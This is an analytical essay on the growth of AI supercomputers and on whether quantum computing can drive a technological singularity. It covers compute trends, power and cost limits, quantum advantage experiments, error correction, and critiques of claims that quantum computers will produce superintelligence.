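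Across the 57 AI supercomputers that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened, speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Power use doubled every year, and hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9. The speed of the leading machine on the TOP500 list grew by a factor of only about 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023. Pilz and colleagues think they found only 10 to 20 percent of all AI supercomputers, and their cost estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, but the trend is far too steep for errors of that size to hide it.

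Progress looks much slower per dollar. Summit provided about 1.7 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar and Colossus about 2.8 × 10^10, only 1.6 times as much after nearly six years. This comparison slightly understates the improvement, because Oak Ridge reportedly got Summit's chips at close to half price. The trend across all 57 machines is better. Speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and cost by a factor of 1.9, which implies that price-performance improved by a factor of about 1.3 a year. That is still well short of the yearly doubling on which Kurzweil based his forecast.

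Colossus 2 arrived about a year ahead of the trend. Pilz and colleagues had projected that the leading machine would match 500,000 H100 chips in June 2026 and a million in June 2027, but Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 already matched 1.11 million in June 2026. The company got the machine early by spending the money sooner, rather than by building it unusually cheaply. The projection for 2027 put the hardware at $25 billion, and a building for a machine of that size would add about $10 billion, bringing the total close to the $35.8 billion that Epoch AI gives as the capital cost of Colossus 2.

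In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. A real fall in the doubling time from nine months to seven would matter because singular growth requires doublings that keep getting shorter. But two years is a short series, and it starts just before Colossus set a new record. Planned sites suggest slower growth. Epoch AI expects the largest in January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with the capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips. Growing from 1.1 million to that level in eighteen months would mean doubling about every ten months. An unannounced project could still change this estimate, since Colossus 2 went from land clearing to more than a million H100-equivalents in sixteen months.

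The table's 300 megawatts for Colossus covers the whole site, including cooling, while its 946 megawatts for Colossus 2 covers only the computing hardware. Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other overheads would raise the second figure to about 1,300 megawatts. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put a different site first, with 1,037 megawatts. Amazon runs that site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. But that month Epoch AI still called Colossus 2 the largest AI data centre by computing capacity, which suggests that New Carlisle gets less computing out of each megawatt.

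### How much of the growth comes from better hardware

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, divides the growth of effective compute into three factors. The computing power that a dollar of hardware buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these factors multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which the report rounds down to 10 because all three are uncertain.

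Since the factors multiply, their shares of the growth have to be calculated from logarithms, here counted as doublings. Growth of 10 times is 3.32 doublings. Better hardware supplies 0.58 of them (about 18 percent) and more spending supplies 1.32 (about 40 percent), which leaves 1.42 (about 42 percent) for algorithms.

The share for algorithms is the least certain. Genewein and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithms improve sixfold a year, which would reduce the share of better hardware to 13 percent. The split between hardware and spending is more certain. Leaving algorithms out, spending supplies about 70 percent of the growth in physical compute, both in the figures of Genewein and colleagues and in those of Pilz and colleagues for the leading machines.

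At 10 times a year, effective compute would grow ten billion times in ten years, while better hardware alone, at 1.5 times a year, would increase it 58 times. Someone who expects a singularity because chips keep improving is therefore relying on a small part of the growth that has made AI models so much better.

Hardware may well have mattered more to AI progress than its 18 percent share suggests. Companies spend more on compute partly because it keeps getting cheaper, and progress in algorithms depends on compute too. Using logarithms to divide up past growth cannot separate causes that depend on one another, so the 18 percent share does not measure how much progress AI would have lost if chips had stopped improving.

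### What more compute has bought

Larger machines matter for a singularity only if people can do more with them. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) estimates how much results improved with each tenfold increase in computing power in five fields where both can be measured. Some of its records go back to the 1950s.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation in results that computing power explains |
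|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go programs | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts in the US | Error falls by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's offshore exploration wells | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85%, after removing the trend over time |

In all five fields, each equal gain requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. In chess, for example, if each player has ten possible moves per turn, a program must consider 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead. Similarly, doubling a weather model's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation.

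If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, a fixed budget will buy ten times as much after almost six years. Cutting the error in a three-day forecast by one more degree would take a thousandfold increase, or about seventeen years. The average error in 2017 was 3 degrees, so that would be a substantial improvement, but the pace would not be explosive.

How bad the returns look depends partly on the units. The chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a gain of 242 points multiplies them by about four. Measured in odds, chess strength rises roughly with compute to the power of 0.6. The returns still diminish, but much less severely than they appear to in rating points. Scientific ability has no comparable scale, so it isn't yet clear whether it grows linearly or exponentially.

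Thompson and colleagues also probably overstate how much computing power contributed. Computers got faster over the same decades in which programmers found better methods, and a correlation cannot easily separate the two. They reply that experiments in these fields had already proved that computing power helps, as when weather forecasters let a model run for longer and check whether its predictions improve. But those experiments don't establish how much of the past gain came from computing power. Their own history of chess shows that better methods mattered too, since a modern program on an ordinary PC from 1994 would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, years before IBM beat him with a supercomputer. The protein estimate is even weaker because it is based on only five programs, two of which are DeepMind's AlphaFold and its successor, whose designers changed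 the method as well as the amount of compute.

Of the five, oil exploration is the closest to scientific discovery, because the easy finds are made first. Without more computing power, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year. With a gain of 43 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, BP needed about 2.1 times as much each year to keep its success rate level, while better hardware alone provides only about 1.5 times as much. In Jones's model, β represents this problem. The exact numbers deserve little trust, because Thompson and colleagues had usable data for only one of the four oil companies they meant to study, and no success rate can keep rising by 43 points.

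For AI models, researchers have found fairly regular "scaling laws", in which a model's prediction errors fall by a roughly constant proportion each time compute grows by a given factor. It is harder to predict which new tasks a model will be able to do as its errors fall. Genewein and colleagues think that if effective compute keeps growing exponentially, capabilities could grow linearly over time, exponentially, or anywhere in between. They see promise in "benchmark stitching", which places results from many tests on one scale even when no single model has results for all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method. It is useful for comparing models from different years, even as older tests become too easy, but a point on the index doesn't represent a fixed amount of capability. A steady rise could therefore reflect steady progress in what models can do or much faster progress.

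Training compute has also become a weaker guide to a model's ability. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was better than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but probably took less compute to train. OpenAI has not published the compute figures for either model. One likely reason is that developers had found that extra compute improved models more in the later stages of training, when a model is trained on problems whose answers a program can check. Genewein and colleagues write that over the past year these stages have begun to use as much compute as the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, or more.

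The final training run uses only part of a developer's compute, because companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. A smaller run therefore does not show that compute has stopped mattering. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned machines were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required.

### How long the growth can last

AI supercomputers are already part of a commercial feedback loop. Investors pay for a bigger machine, the company trains a better model on it, and the model attracts customers and more investment. Pilz and colleagues think the growth since 2019 was both a result and a cause of AI's rising economic importance. This loop doesn't require AI that can design chips. It has lasted longer than many people expected, and it is the best reason to think scaling will continue for at least a few more years.

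The sites for that growth are already under construction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that within two years the largest training run could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100 chips, and the sites planned for early 2028 would be large enough for it. It also projected that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which was somewhat too high, since the site had 1.1 million that August. Developers can also combine sites. Google reportedly trained its first Gemini model on several supercomputers at once, and OpenAI reportedly did the same with GPT-4.5.

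Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth in compute. The compute used in the largest runs has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year, faster than the performance of the machines, because developers have also made the runs 1.4 times longer each year. If that continued, the largest runs of 2030 would last about sixteen months. Runs that long would not make sense, because a developer who started later, with better chips and algorithms, could still finish with a better model.

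Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to be the main constraint. The leading machines do about 1.34 times as much computing per watt each year, so getting 2.5 times faster each year requires roughly doubling their power. On that trend the leading machine of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. In early 2025 no known data centre campus had passed 1 gigawatt. New Carlisle had done so by November 2026, so companies can find power faster than sceptics feared. SpaceXAI got Colossus 2 running quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval sooner there.

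The next few doublings will be harder. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. That would match the trend for that year, but the trend reaches 5 gigawatts in 2029, and no tracked site comes close. Training across several sites would ease the problem for the developer, but there would still have to be enough power stations to supply them all.

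Chip supply looks less tight in the long run. Pilz and colleagues estimate that factories could make between 7 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, while the leading machine would need about 2 million. At the low end of that range, a single machine would take more than a quarter of the world's output. China has been held back by its lack of access to the best chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia runs on the company's own chips and has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

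AI chips also depend on memory, because a processor can only calculate with numbers that have reached it. Designers therefore surround the processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which can deliver data very quickly. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, chips may spend more time moving data than calculating, whether between memory and processor or from one chip to another. Adding more chips would then bring less and less extra speed, even if the factories could supply them.

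Money is the firmest limit, because spending has grown much faster than the economy. Epoch AI expects the capital cost of Colossus 2 to reach $58 billion in early 2027. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading machine of 2030 will need $200 billion in hardware, plus about $90 billion for the building. The largest technology companies could perhaps afford that if AI earned enough. But if the cost of the leading machine, $35.8 billion in 2026, kept growing 1.9 times a year, a single machine would cost more by 2039 than the world now produces in a year. Once spending grows no faster than the economy, physical compute will grow little faster than hardware improves, about 1.5 times a year, unless AI makes either the economy grow or chips improve much faster.

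## Google's quantum chips and the tasks on which they beat supercomputers

Companies have made supercomputers faster mostly by paying for more chips and more electricity. For some problems, a quantum computer could in principle avoid the need for either, because it takes far fewer steps. Google has announced three times that one of its quantum chips took minutes or hours to finish a task that would take a leading supercomputer years. The chips did what Google said, but all three tasks suit quantum computers unusually well, and ordinary computers later caught up on the first.

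### How a quantum computer works

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can also be in a superposition, a combination of the two. Two numbers called amplitudes describe the combination, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit always gives 0 or 1, and the squared magnitude of each amplitude is the probability of getting the corresponding result. Measuring also destroys the superposition, so nobody can read the amplitudes afterward.

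Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. Suppose a qubit starts at 0 and goes through an operation, or gate, that works like a coin toss, so that a measurement would give 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the qubit goes through the same gate twice before anyone measures it, the result is always 0, whereas a coin is just as random after two tosses as after one. The qubit has two routes to 1, with amplitudes of +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. The two routes to 0 have amplitudes of +0.5 each, which add up to 1. Physicists call this interference.

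A set of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for every possible string of n zeros and ones. For 53 qubits that is about 9 × 10^15, and a single gate can change all of them. A quantum computer can, roughly speaking, try every answer at once, but it can't simply read off the best one, as is popularly believed. A program can put a million candidate answers into superposition and test them together, but a measurement then returns one of them at random. The right one comes up one time in a million, which is no better than guessing. Each run on 53 qubits ends with 53 zeros and ones, and the mathematician Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that nobody can read more than n bits of information out of n qubits.

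A useful quantum algorithm therefore has to arrange the interference so that wrong answers cancel before the measurement. Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm does this gradually. With a million candidates, the right answer starts with an amplitude of 1/1000. Each step increases the amplitude by at most 2/1000, and after about 785 steps a measurement almost certainly gives the right answer. An ordinary computer would need half a million tries on average. For most problems, nobody knows how to arrange a cancellation that saves more steps than this, or any steps at all.

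### Google's three announcements

| Experiment | Task | Time on the quantum chip | Google's estimate for a supercomputer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycamore, October 2019 | Sampling from a random circuit | 200 seconds | 10,000 years | 1.6 billion |
| Willow, December 2024 | Sampling from a random circuit | Under 5 minutes | 10^25 years | 10^30 |
| Quantum Echoes, October 2025 | Measuring how a disturbance spreads | About 2 hours | 3.2 years | 13,000 |

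In quantum computing, a circuit is a sequence of gates. For the Sycamore experiment, Google's team chose the gates at random, ran the sequence on 53 qubits a million times and recorded the string of zeros and ones from each run. Interference makes some strings more likely than others. To produce a similar sample, an ordinary computer has to calculate those probabilities, and for long enough circuits each extra qubit roughly doubles the work. The physicist Dominik Hangleiter calls the task nearly useless, since researchers chose it only because it is easy for a quantum chip and hard for anything else (Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*).

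Sycamore's fidelity, roughly the share of runs that finish without an error, was 0.2 percent, according to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024). Nearly all of the million strings were therefore noise, and Google's claim relied on a small statistical excess of the likelier strings. Google could not check that excess directly, because doing so requires the strings' probabilities, which are too hard to calculate. Instead, it extrapolated from smaller and simplified circuits.

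IBM, which had built Summit, the supercomputer in Google's comparison, replied the same week. It argued that Summit could do the job in two and a half days with perfect fidelity if it kept all the amplitudes on its hard disks. IBM never ran the calculation, but other groups soon found better methods. *Solving the sampling problem of the Sycamore quantum circuits* (2021) describes a simulation that took about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors. By 2023, according to *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023), several groups had algorithms ten orders of magnitude faster than those in Google's paper. If that figure is right, it cuts Google's estimate of 10,000 years to about half a minute, which is less time than Sycamore needed.

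Estimates for later chips fell in the same way. In June 2021 a Chinese team ran a similar task on 56 qubits of its Zuchongzhi processor in 1.2 hours and estimated that the best supercomputer would need at least eight years (*Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021)). Another group soon cut the estimate to a few days on a machine with thousands of graphics processors. But nobody seems to have carried out that simulation, and Hangleiter knows of no successful simulation of any of the larger random-circuit experiments since. He thinks quantum advantage, meaning a quantum computer doing a defined task faster than any known method on ordinary computers, is now well established, but fewer than half of the other researchers in the field he informally polled agreed. He suspects, plausibly, that many stopped paying attention after Sycamore was simulated,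 though that simulation is little evidence that experiments with many more qubits and fewer errors can be simulated too.

Willow's figure of 10^25 years, far longer than the age of the universe, got most of the headlines in December 2024. It is an estimate of how long a supercomputer would need for the same kind of task, using the best methods then known. Better methods could reduce it greatly and still leave ordinary computers slower than Willow. Willow's other result matters more for the future of the technology.

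### Error correction

Qubits make mistakes far more often than transistors do. In the best superconducting chips, a gate on two qubits fails once in several hundred uses, so a program of a million gates would almost never finish correctly. Engineers can protect the information in one logical qubit by spreading it over many physical ones, since quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state as a backup. They repeatedly measure extra qubits to find where an error has occurred without revealing the information itself, and an ordinary computer works out the correction.

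A larger group of qubits can survive more errors, but it also has more parts that can fail. Adding qubits therefore helps only if the error rate of each one is below a certain threshold. Researchers had known this since the 1990s, and Willow was the first superconducting chip to show it clearly. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reports that each increase of two in the code distance, a measure of how many errors the group can withstand, cut the group's error rate by a factor of 2.14. The largest group had 101 qubits and a distance of 7, and it made an error in 0.143 percent of its correction cycles, each of which took about a millionth of a second.

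On that scaling, reaching an error rate of one in a million cycles would take ten more increases, to a distance of 27. A single logical qubit would then need about 1,450 physical qubits, and Willow has 105. In the experiment, the logical qubit only had to keep its state, not perform a calculation. When the team used a simpler code to look for much rarer faults, it found that errors striking many qubits together still appeared about once an hour. Engineers would have to remove these errors to run a long calculation, because adding more qubits doesn't help much against errors that hit a whole group at once.

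### Quantum Echoes

The 2025 experiment came closer to a scientific measurement. Google's team ran a circuit forwards, disturbed a few qubits, ran the circuit backwards and measured how much the disturbance had affected another qubit. The team then repeated the whole sequence, which made the result depend on interference between many paths. *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (2025) describes the main test, which used 65 qubits of a 103-qubit chip. The output is an average value instead of a list of random strings, so a second quantum computer that repeats the experiment should get the same number.

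The team also tried hard to beat its own chip with ordinary computers. On 40-qubit circuits, which are small enough to calculate exactly, a good approximate method was about as accurate as the chip when the sequence ran once. When it ran twice and the team isolated the interference effect, the chip's signal was 3.9 times its error, compared with 1.1 times for the approximation. None of the other shortcuts the team tried worked either. To estimate how much computation an exact answer would take for the 65-qubit circuits, Google used 1,200 processors for up to 24 hours to search for the least demanding method. This is better evidence than Google had for its Sycamore estimate, but it covers only the methods its team thought of.

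To demonstrate a practical use, the team recovered one unknown property of a quantum system by comparing the system's echoes with those from the chip. The system had only 34 qubits and an ordinary computer had generated its data, so nobody needed the chip to find the property. Chemists could one day use the method to interpret measurements of real molecules. The claimed speed-up of 13,000 times is far smaller than Willow's 10^30, but it is probably more meaningful.

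### The strongest results of 2026

On 30 July 2026, IBM and its partners announced three results and challenged others to prove them wrong (Greene, 2026, *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'*), which someone did within weeks.

In the first result, researchers from IBM and the University of Chicago ran a random-looking circuit on 70 logical qubits in about 15 minutes. IBM (2026) said leading methods on ordinary computers would have needed "infeasible amounts of time". In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 strings that IBM had published. This took 37.3 minutes on 256 Nvidia H100 chips, about a thousandth of the number of chips in Colossus. They estimated that producing equivalent samples would take 10.6 minutes.

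They succeeded because the qubits lay in a line. IBM had assumed that a simulation would need a table of 2^43 numbers. Manabe and colleagues worked along the line from one end to the other, instead of following the circuit forward in time, and needed a table of only 2^35, which is 256 times smaller. Their calculation also confirmed that IBM's chip had been about as accurate as IBM said, though the problem was easier than IBM had thought.

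IBM's team then joined the ends of the line to make a ring and invited the three critics to become co-authors. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version, which has 64 qubits and produced 1,389 samples in 14.5 minutes. Manabe and colleagues accept that their exact method cannot practically simulate it. Its fidelity is also much higher than Sycamore's, at least 34.9 percent compared with 0.2 percent. But the team achieved this by discarding the runs in which it detected errors, and it kept only about one run in 2,600. Larger circuits would require discarding even more, so Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that the approach cannot scale up indefinitely.

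The other two announcements concerned physics problems. In the first, IBM and the Japanese institute RIKEN simulated a grid of tiny magnets. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reports that methods running on the supercomputer Fugaku began to give conflicting results as the simulated time increased, while IBM's results stayed stable and were confirmed by a quantum computer from another company, Quantinuum (*Bilim dünyasında tarihi eşik*). This result calls for some caution, because researchers using ordinary computers had reproduced an earlier quantum simulation of a similar model by making better use of its structure (*Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms*, 2025). In the second, IBM and the software company Algorithmiq simulated a material with an irregular structure. The evidence here is much more convincing than an estimate in a press release, because they had posted the problem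 publicly eight months earlier and no ordinary method had yet given reliable answers across its whole range (IBM (2026)).

In September a group at the company BlueQubit returned to random circuits, using an IBM chip that paying customers can access over the internet. Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, collected a million samples from 61 qubits of the Nighthawk r2 chip in 19 seconds. They estimate that the supercomputer Frontier would need about 110 years. Starr (2026), in *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer*, rightly adds that this figure assumes one particular method and that better algorithms could reduce it dramatically. The estimate does favor Frontier by assuming it has unlimited memory. But fidelity was again only about 0.2 percent,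 and an ordinary computer could match the chip's score on the usual test with far less computation, by producing strings that resemble the right ones without simulating the circuit.

### Which problems get a speed-up

The largest known quantum speed-ups are exponential. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers into primes, which would defeat much of the encryption used on the internet. Seth Lloyd showed in 1996 that quantum computers can efficiently simulate other quantum systems, including molecules and materials. On an ordinary computer, an exact simulation of 100 interacting particles with two states each takes about 10^30 numbers. Each added particle doubles that total, while a quantum computer needs only one more qubit and somewhat more gates. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't do these tasks quickly, but decades of effort have produced no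 fast method. Chemists already have good enough approximations for many molecules, so the quantum advantage applies mainly to the difficult ones.

Quantum computers offer only a quadratic speed-up for searching unsorted candidates, because Grover's algorithm replaces N tests with about √N steps. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can do better when the problem has no structure to exploit. Nobody knows of a useful quantum speed-up for most of what computers do, such as sorting records, serving web pages or editing video. A quantum computer would run those programs far more slowly than a phone.

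Each quantum operation is slow, and much faster ones are unlikely with current technology, according to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms*. Any advantage therefore has to come from needing fewer operations, by a large enough margin to make up for the slowness.

### When a quantum search breaks even

Suppose an ordinary machine tests 10^15 candidates per second and a quantum computer performs 10^4 search steps per second (both speeds are invented). To search N candidates, the ordinary machine takes N/10^15 seconds and the quantum computer takes about √N/10^4 seconds.

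| Candidates | Ordinary machine | Quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 10^22 | 116 days | 116 days |
| 10^26 | 3,200 years | 32 years |

The quantum computer and the ordinary computer both take 116 days on a problem with 10^22 candidates. The ordinary computer is faster on smaller problems. On a problem large enough for the quantum computer to be a hundred times faster, it still takes 32 years.

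More generally, if the ordinary machine tests c candidates per second and the quantum computer takes q steps per second, they tie after c/q² seconds. Making the quantum gates ten times faster would bring the tie forward from 116 days to 28 hours. Using a hundred ordinary machines against the original quantum computer would push it back from 116 days to 32 years. A hundred quantum computers would search only ten times faster than one, because each would search a hundredth of the candidates, which takes a tenth of the time.

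Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) did the same calculation with realistic figures in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*. Their employer, Microsoft, builds quantum computers, so they had no obvious reason to be pessimistic. They compared a hypothetical future quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits and 10-microsecond gates to one custom chip with as many transistors as Nvidia's A100. The quantum computer could do about 10,500 multiplications of 16-bit numbers per second, and the chip could do about 5.5 × 10^14.

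They then worked out how complicated the test of each candidate could be if the quantum computer had to win within a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

| Speed-up | 16-bit multiplications allowed per test | Simple logical operations allowed per test |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.2 | 68 |
| Cubic | 45,800 | 12.5 million |
| Quartic | 2.8 million | 712 million |

With a quadratic speed-up, the quantum computer doesn't have time for even one multiplication per test. With one, it would need about two months to draw level with the ordinary chip, or about ten years if the multiplication were of 32-bit integers. Practical problems usually need far more arithmetic than that to test a candidate. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quadratic speed-ups won't be enough. Their conclusion is hard to dispute because they made very optimistic assumptions about the quantum computer and compared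 it with only a single ordinary chip.

Their quantum computer also reads data slowly, at about one gigabit per second, a ten-thousandth of the chip's rate. It would therefore lose on any task that consists mostly of going through a large database. That leaves problems with small inputs and exponential speed-ups, above all in chemistry and materials science. These are important fields, but a breakthrough in them would not make computers faster in general.

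### Neven's law

In 2019 Hartmut Neven, the head of Google's quantum laboratory, said that quantum computers were gaining on ordinary ones at a doubly exponential rate. Quanta Magazine's *A New Law to Describe Quantum Computing's Rise?* (2019) traces the idea to December 2018, when Google's team could reproduce a calculation from its best quantum chip on a laptop. In January, reproducing the calculation from an improved chip took a powerful desktop computer. By February no computer in the building was powerful enough, and Neven had to ask for time on Google's server network.

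Neven's law combines two exponentials. The work of simulating n qubits grows roughly as 2^n, and Neven expected n itself to grow exponentially as error rates fell. If n starts at 10 and doubles each period, the simulation takes about 10^3 operations, then 10^6, 10^12 and 10^24. Like Kurzweil's double exponential, this growth stays finite at every date.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Quanta of Solace* that the law measures how hard it is to simulate the best quantum chip on a fixed ordinary computer. This is an odd measure of computing power. No supercomputer could come close to simulating a glass of water exactly, yet nobody would call the glass a powerful computer. The measure also leaves out progress on ordinary computers. Andrew Childs, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Maryland, objected at the time that because both quantum and ordinary computers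 were improving, he found it hard to call the trend doubly exponential.

The experiments on random circuits give a fair test, since they were designed to be as hard to simulate as possible.

| Published | Maker of the chip | Qubits in the circuit | Error per two-qubit gate | Error per measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Google | 53 | 0.6% | 4% |
| 2024 | Google | 67 | 0.4% | 1% |
| 2025 | University of Science and Technology of China | 83 | 0.4% | 1% |
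| 2025 | Quantinuum | 56 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 2026 | Quantinuum | 98 | Below 0.15% | Below 0.15% |
| 2026 | IBM | 61 | 0.19% | 0.8% |

The largest circuit grew from 53 qubits to 98 in seven years. If the number had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would have reached about 600. Chips can hold more qubits, and IBM built one with 1,121 in 2023, but errors make so many hard to use together. IBM's newer chips have fewer but better qubits. *Cross-Platform Benchmarking of GHZ-State Generation in Quantum Processors via Cloud Services* (2026) lists 156 for the latest Heron chip and 120 for Nighthawk. The second version of Nighthawk, which came nine months after the first, has the same number of qubits, but fewer errors raised the fidelity of deep circuits more than tenfold.

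An increase from 53 to 98 qubits fits both a straight line of about six more qubits a year and an exponential that doubles every eight years. If the number of qubits grows linearly, the difficulty of simulation grows only exponentially, by a factor of about 85 a year. If the number grows exponentially, Neven's law is technically correct, but the growth is much slower than his story about the laptop suggests. There are too few data points to tell which is right. The two should differ clearly by 2034, with about 150 qubits on the straight line and nearly 200 on the exponential.

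Progress on ordinary computers has cancelled part of this gain. Better algorithms cut the Sycamore estimate by ten orders of magnitude, equivalent to about 33 qubits, while the largest circuits gained 45. This comparison probably overstates how far ordinary computers have kept up, because some shortcuts that work on Sycamore's noisy circuit don't work on larger, cleaner ones. But Neven's law doesn't account for this progress at all.

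The number of operations a quantum computer can perform before an error ruins the result is a better guide to its usefulness. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that sampling experiments need between a thousand and a million operations, early practical uses between a million and a billion, and broad uses such as chemistry between a billion and a trillion. At IBM's error rate of 0.19 percent, an error occurs about once every 500 two-qubit gates, compared with once every 170 in Google's 2019 chip. If error rates keep halving about every four years, as these two figures imply, superconducting chips will take more than forty years to reach a million gates between errors.

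Error correction could get there much sooner, and Hangleiter expects the next generation of machines to perform up to a million operations on 100 logical qubits. With qubits as good as Willow's, 100 logical qubits would require roughly 145,000 physical ones, so builders will need better qubits or codes that use fewer physical qubits.

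## The claim that quantum computers will produce superintelligence

A quantum computer that mainly helps chemists would be useful but would hardly change the world. But some writers expect quantum computers to produce superintelligence, which *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Such a machine could start Good's intelligence explosion even if quantum computers never made ordinary computing faster.

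### Who makes the claim

Grabowska and Gunia (2024) give the most detailed critique in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*. They trace the idea to Bostrom, who they say linked superintelligence to growth in computing power driven by quantum technology. This overstates his view, since Bostrom based his forecast on Moore's law and mentioned quantum computing only in a note about the longer term, qualified with "maybe". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom they also cite, was just as tentative in 2013, when he listed quantum computing among many technologies that might play a part in a singularity.

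The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy went further, arguing in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that quantum computers would avoid most of the limits that computational complexity sets for today's machines. The physicist Michio Kaku reached many more readers with his 2023 bestseller *Quantum Supremacy*. Most of his promises concern cancer, ageing, energy and the climate, but he also wrote that quantum computers can tackle problems that ordinary ones can never solve, "even with an infinite amount of time".

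Press articles have made the boldest claims. OODA Loop's *Quantum Computing Could Achieve Singularity In 2025* (2025) uses "singularity" to mean only a "ChatGPT moment", in which quantum computing suddenly becomes popular. McCarthy (2026), in *AI Has Your Head Spinning?*, calls quantum computing a hardware revolution that could make AI much more powerful, but doesn't explain how. Quantum Zeitgeist's *The Compute Singularity and Quantum Computing’s Inevitable Role* gives the fullest version of the claim, describing a loop in which AI finds better materials for quantum computers and improves their error correction, and the better quantum computers then train more powerful AI.

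These writers have different mechanisms in mind. A quantum computer might calculate things that no ordinary computer can calculate at all, or it might train AI much faster. It might reproduce a mind, if minds depend on quantum effects. It might also simulate materials so well that engineers could build better ordinary chips.

### Computing the uncomputable

There are some problems that no computer can solve, however fast it is. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code, then stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever and runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no perfect checker can exist.

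Hypercomputation is calculation beyond Turing's limit. Quantum computers seemed a promising way to achieve it because a qubit's amplitudes can take infinitely many values, so in theory a qubit can store an unlimited amount of information. Grabowska and Gunia reply that nobody could read that information, since Holevo's theorem allows only one bit per qubit. Physics also limits how much information fits into a finite space, which excludes amplitudes of infinite precision. Other proposals for hypercomputation also need something infinite, such as infinitely many steps in a finite time.

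Aaronson, in *Book Review*, replies to Kaku that an ordinary computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can by keeping track of all the amplitudes, though it may need exponentially more time. Quantum computers can therefore solve some problems faster, but they can't solve any that an ordinary computer couldn't solve given enough time, so Kaku's sentence about infinite time is false. Sanders, in *Guest Post*, also accuses Kaku's book of recycling points that specialists debunked long ago.

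Refuting hypercomputation weakens the case for superintelligence much less than Grabowska and Gunia suppose. They hold that a singularity through quantum computers seems to require breaking Turing's limit, but Good's scenario does not require this. Engineers design better chips without solving Turing's problem, and a machine that designs chips better than they do could do the same. Yampolskiy likewise argues that a superintelligence need not solve undecidable problems, because there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. A quantum computer that made research a thousand times faster would matter a great deal, even if every step were computable.

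Grabowska and Gunia also blur the difference between impossible and slow computations. They write that before Shor's algorithm, no machine could factor integers in finite time. In fact, any computer can do it eventually by trying every possible divisor. They use "quantum supremacy" to mean overcoming such limits, and conclude that it doesn't look feasible. Most physicists use the term to mean quantum advantage, which several experiments have probably achieved.

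The paper's hardware figures were out of date when it appeared. It names chips of 72 and 65 qubits as the largest, although IBM had built one with 1,121 the year before. Its evidence on error correction is a Google experiment in which 32 extra qubits cut the error rate by less than 4 percent. Google's Willow chip has since more than halved the rate with each increase in code distance. Practical doubts about large quantum computers were reasonable in 2024, and some still are, but they need newer evidence.

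### Problems that take too long

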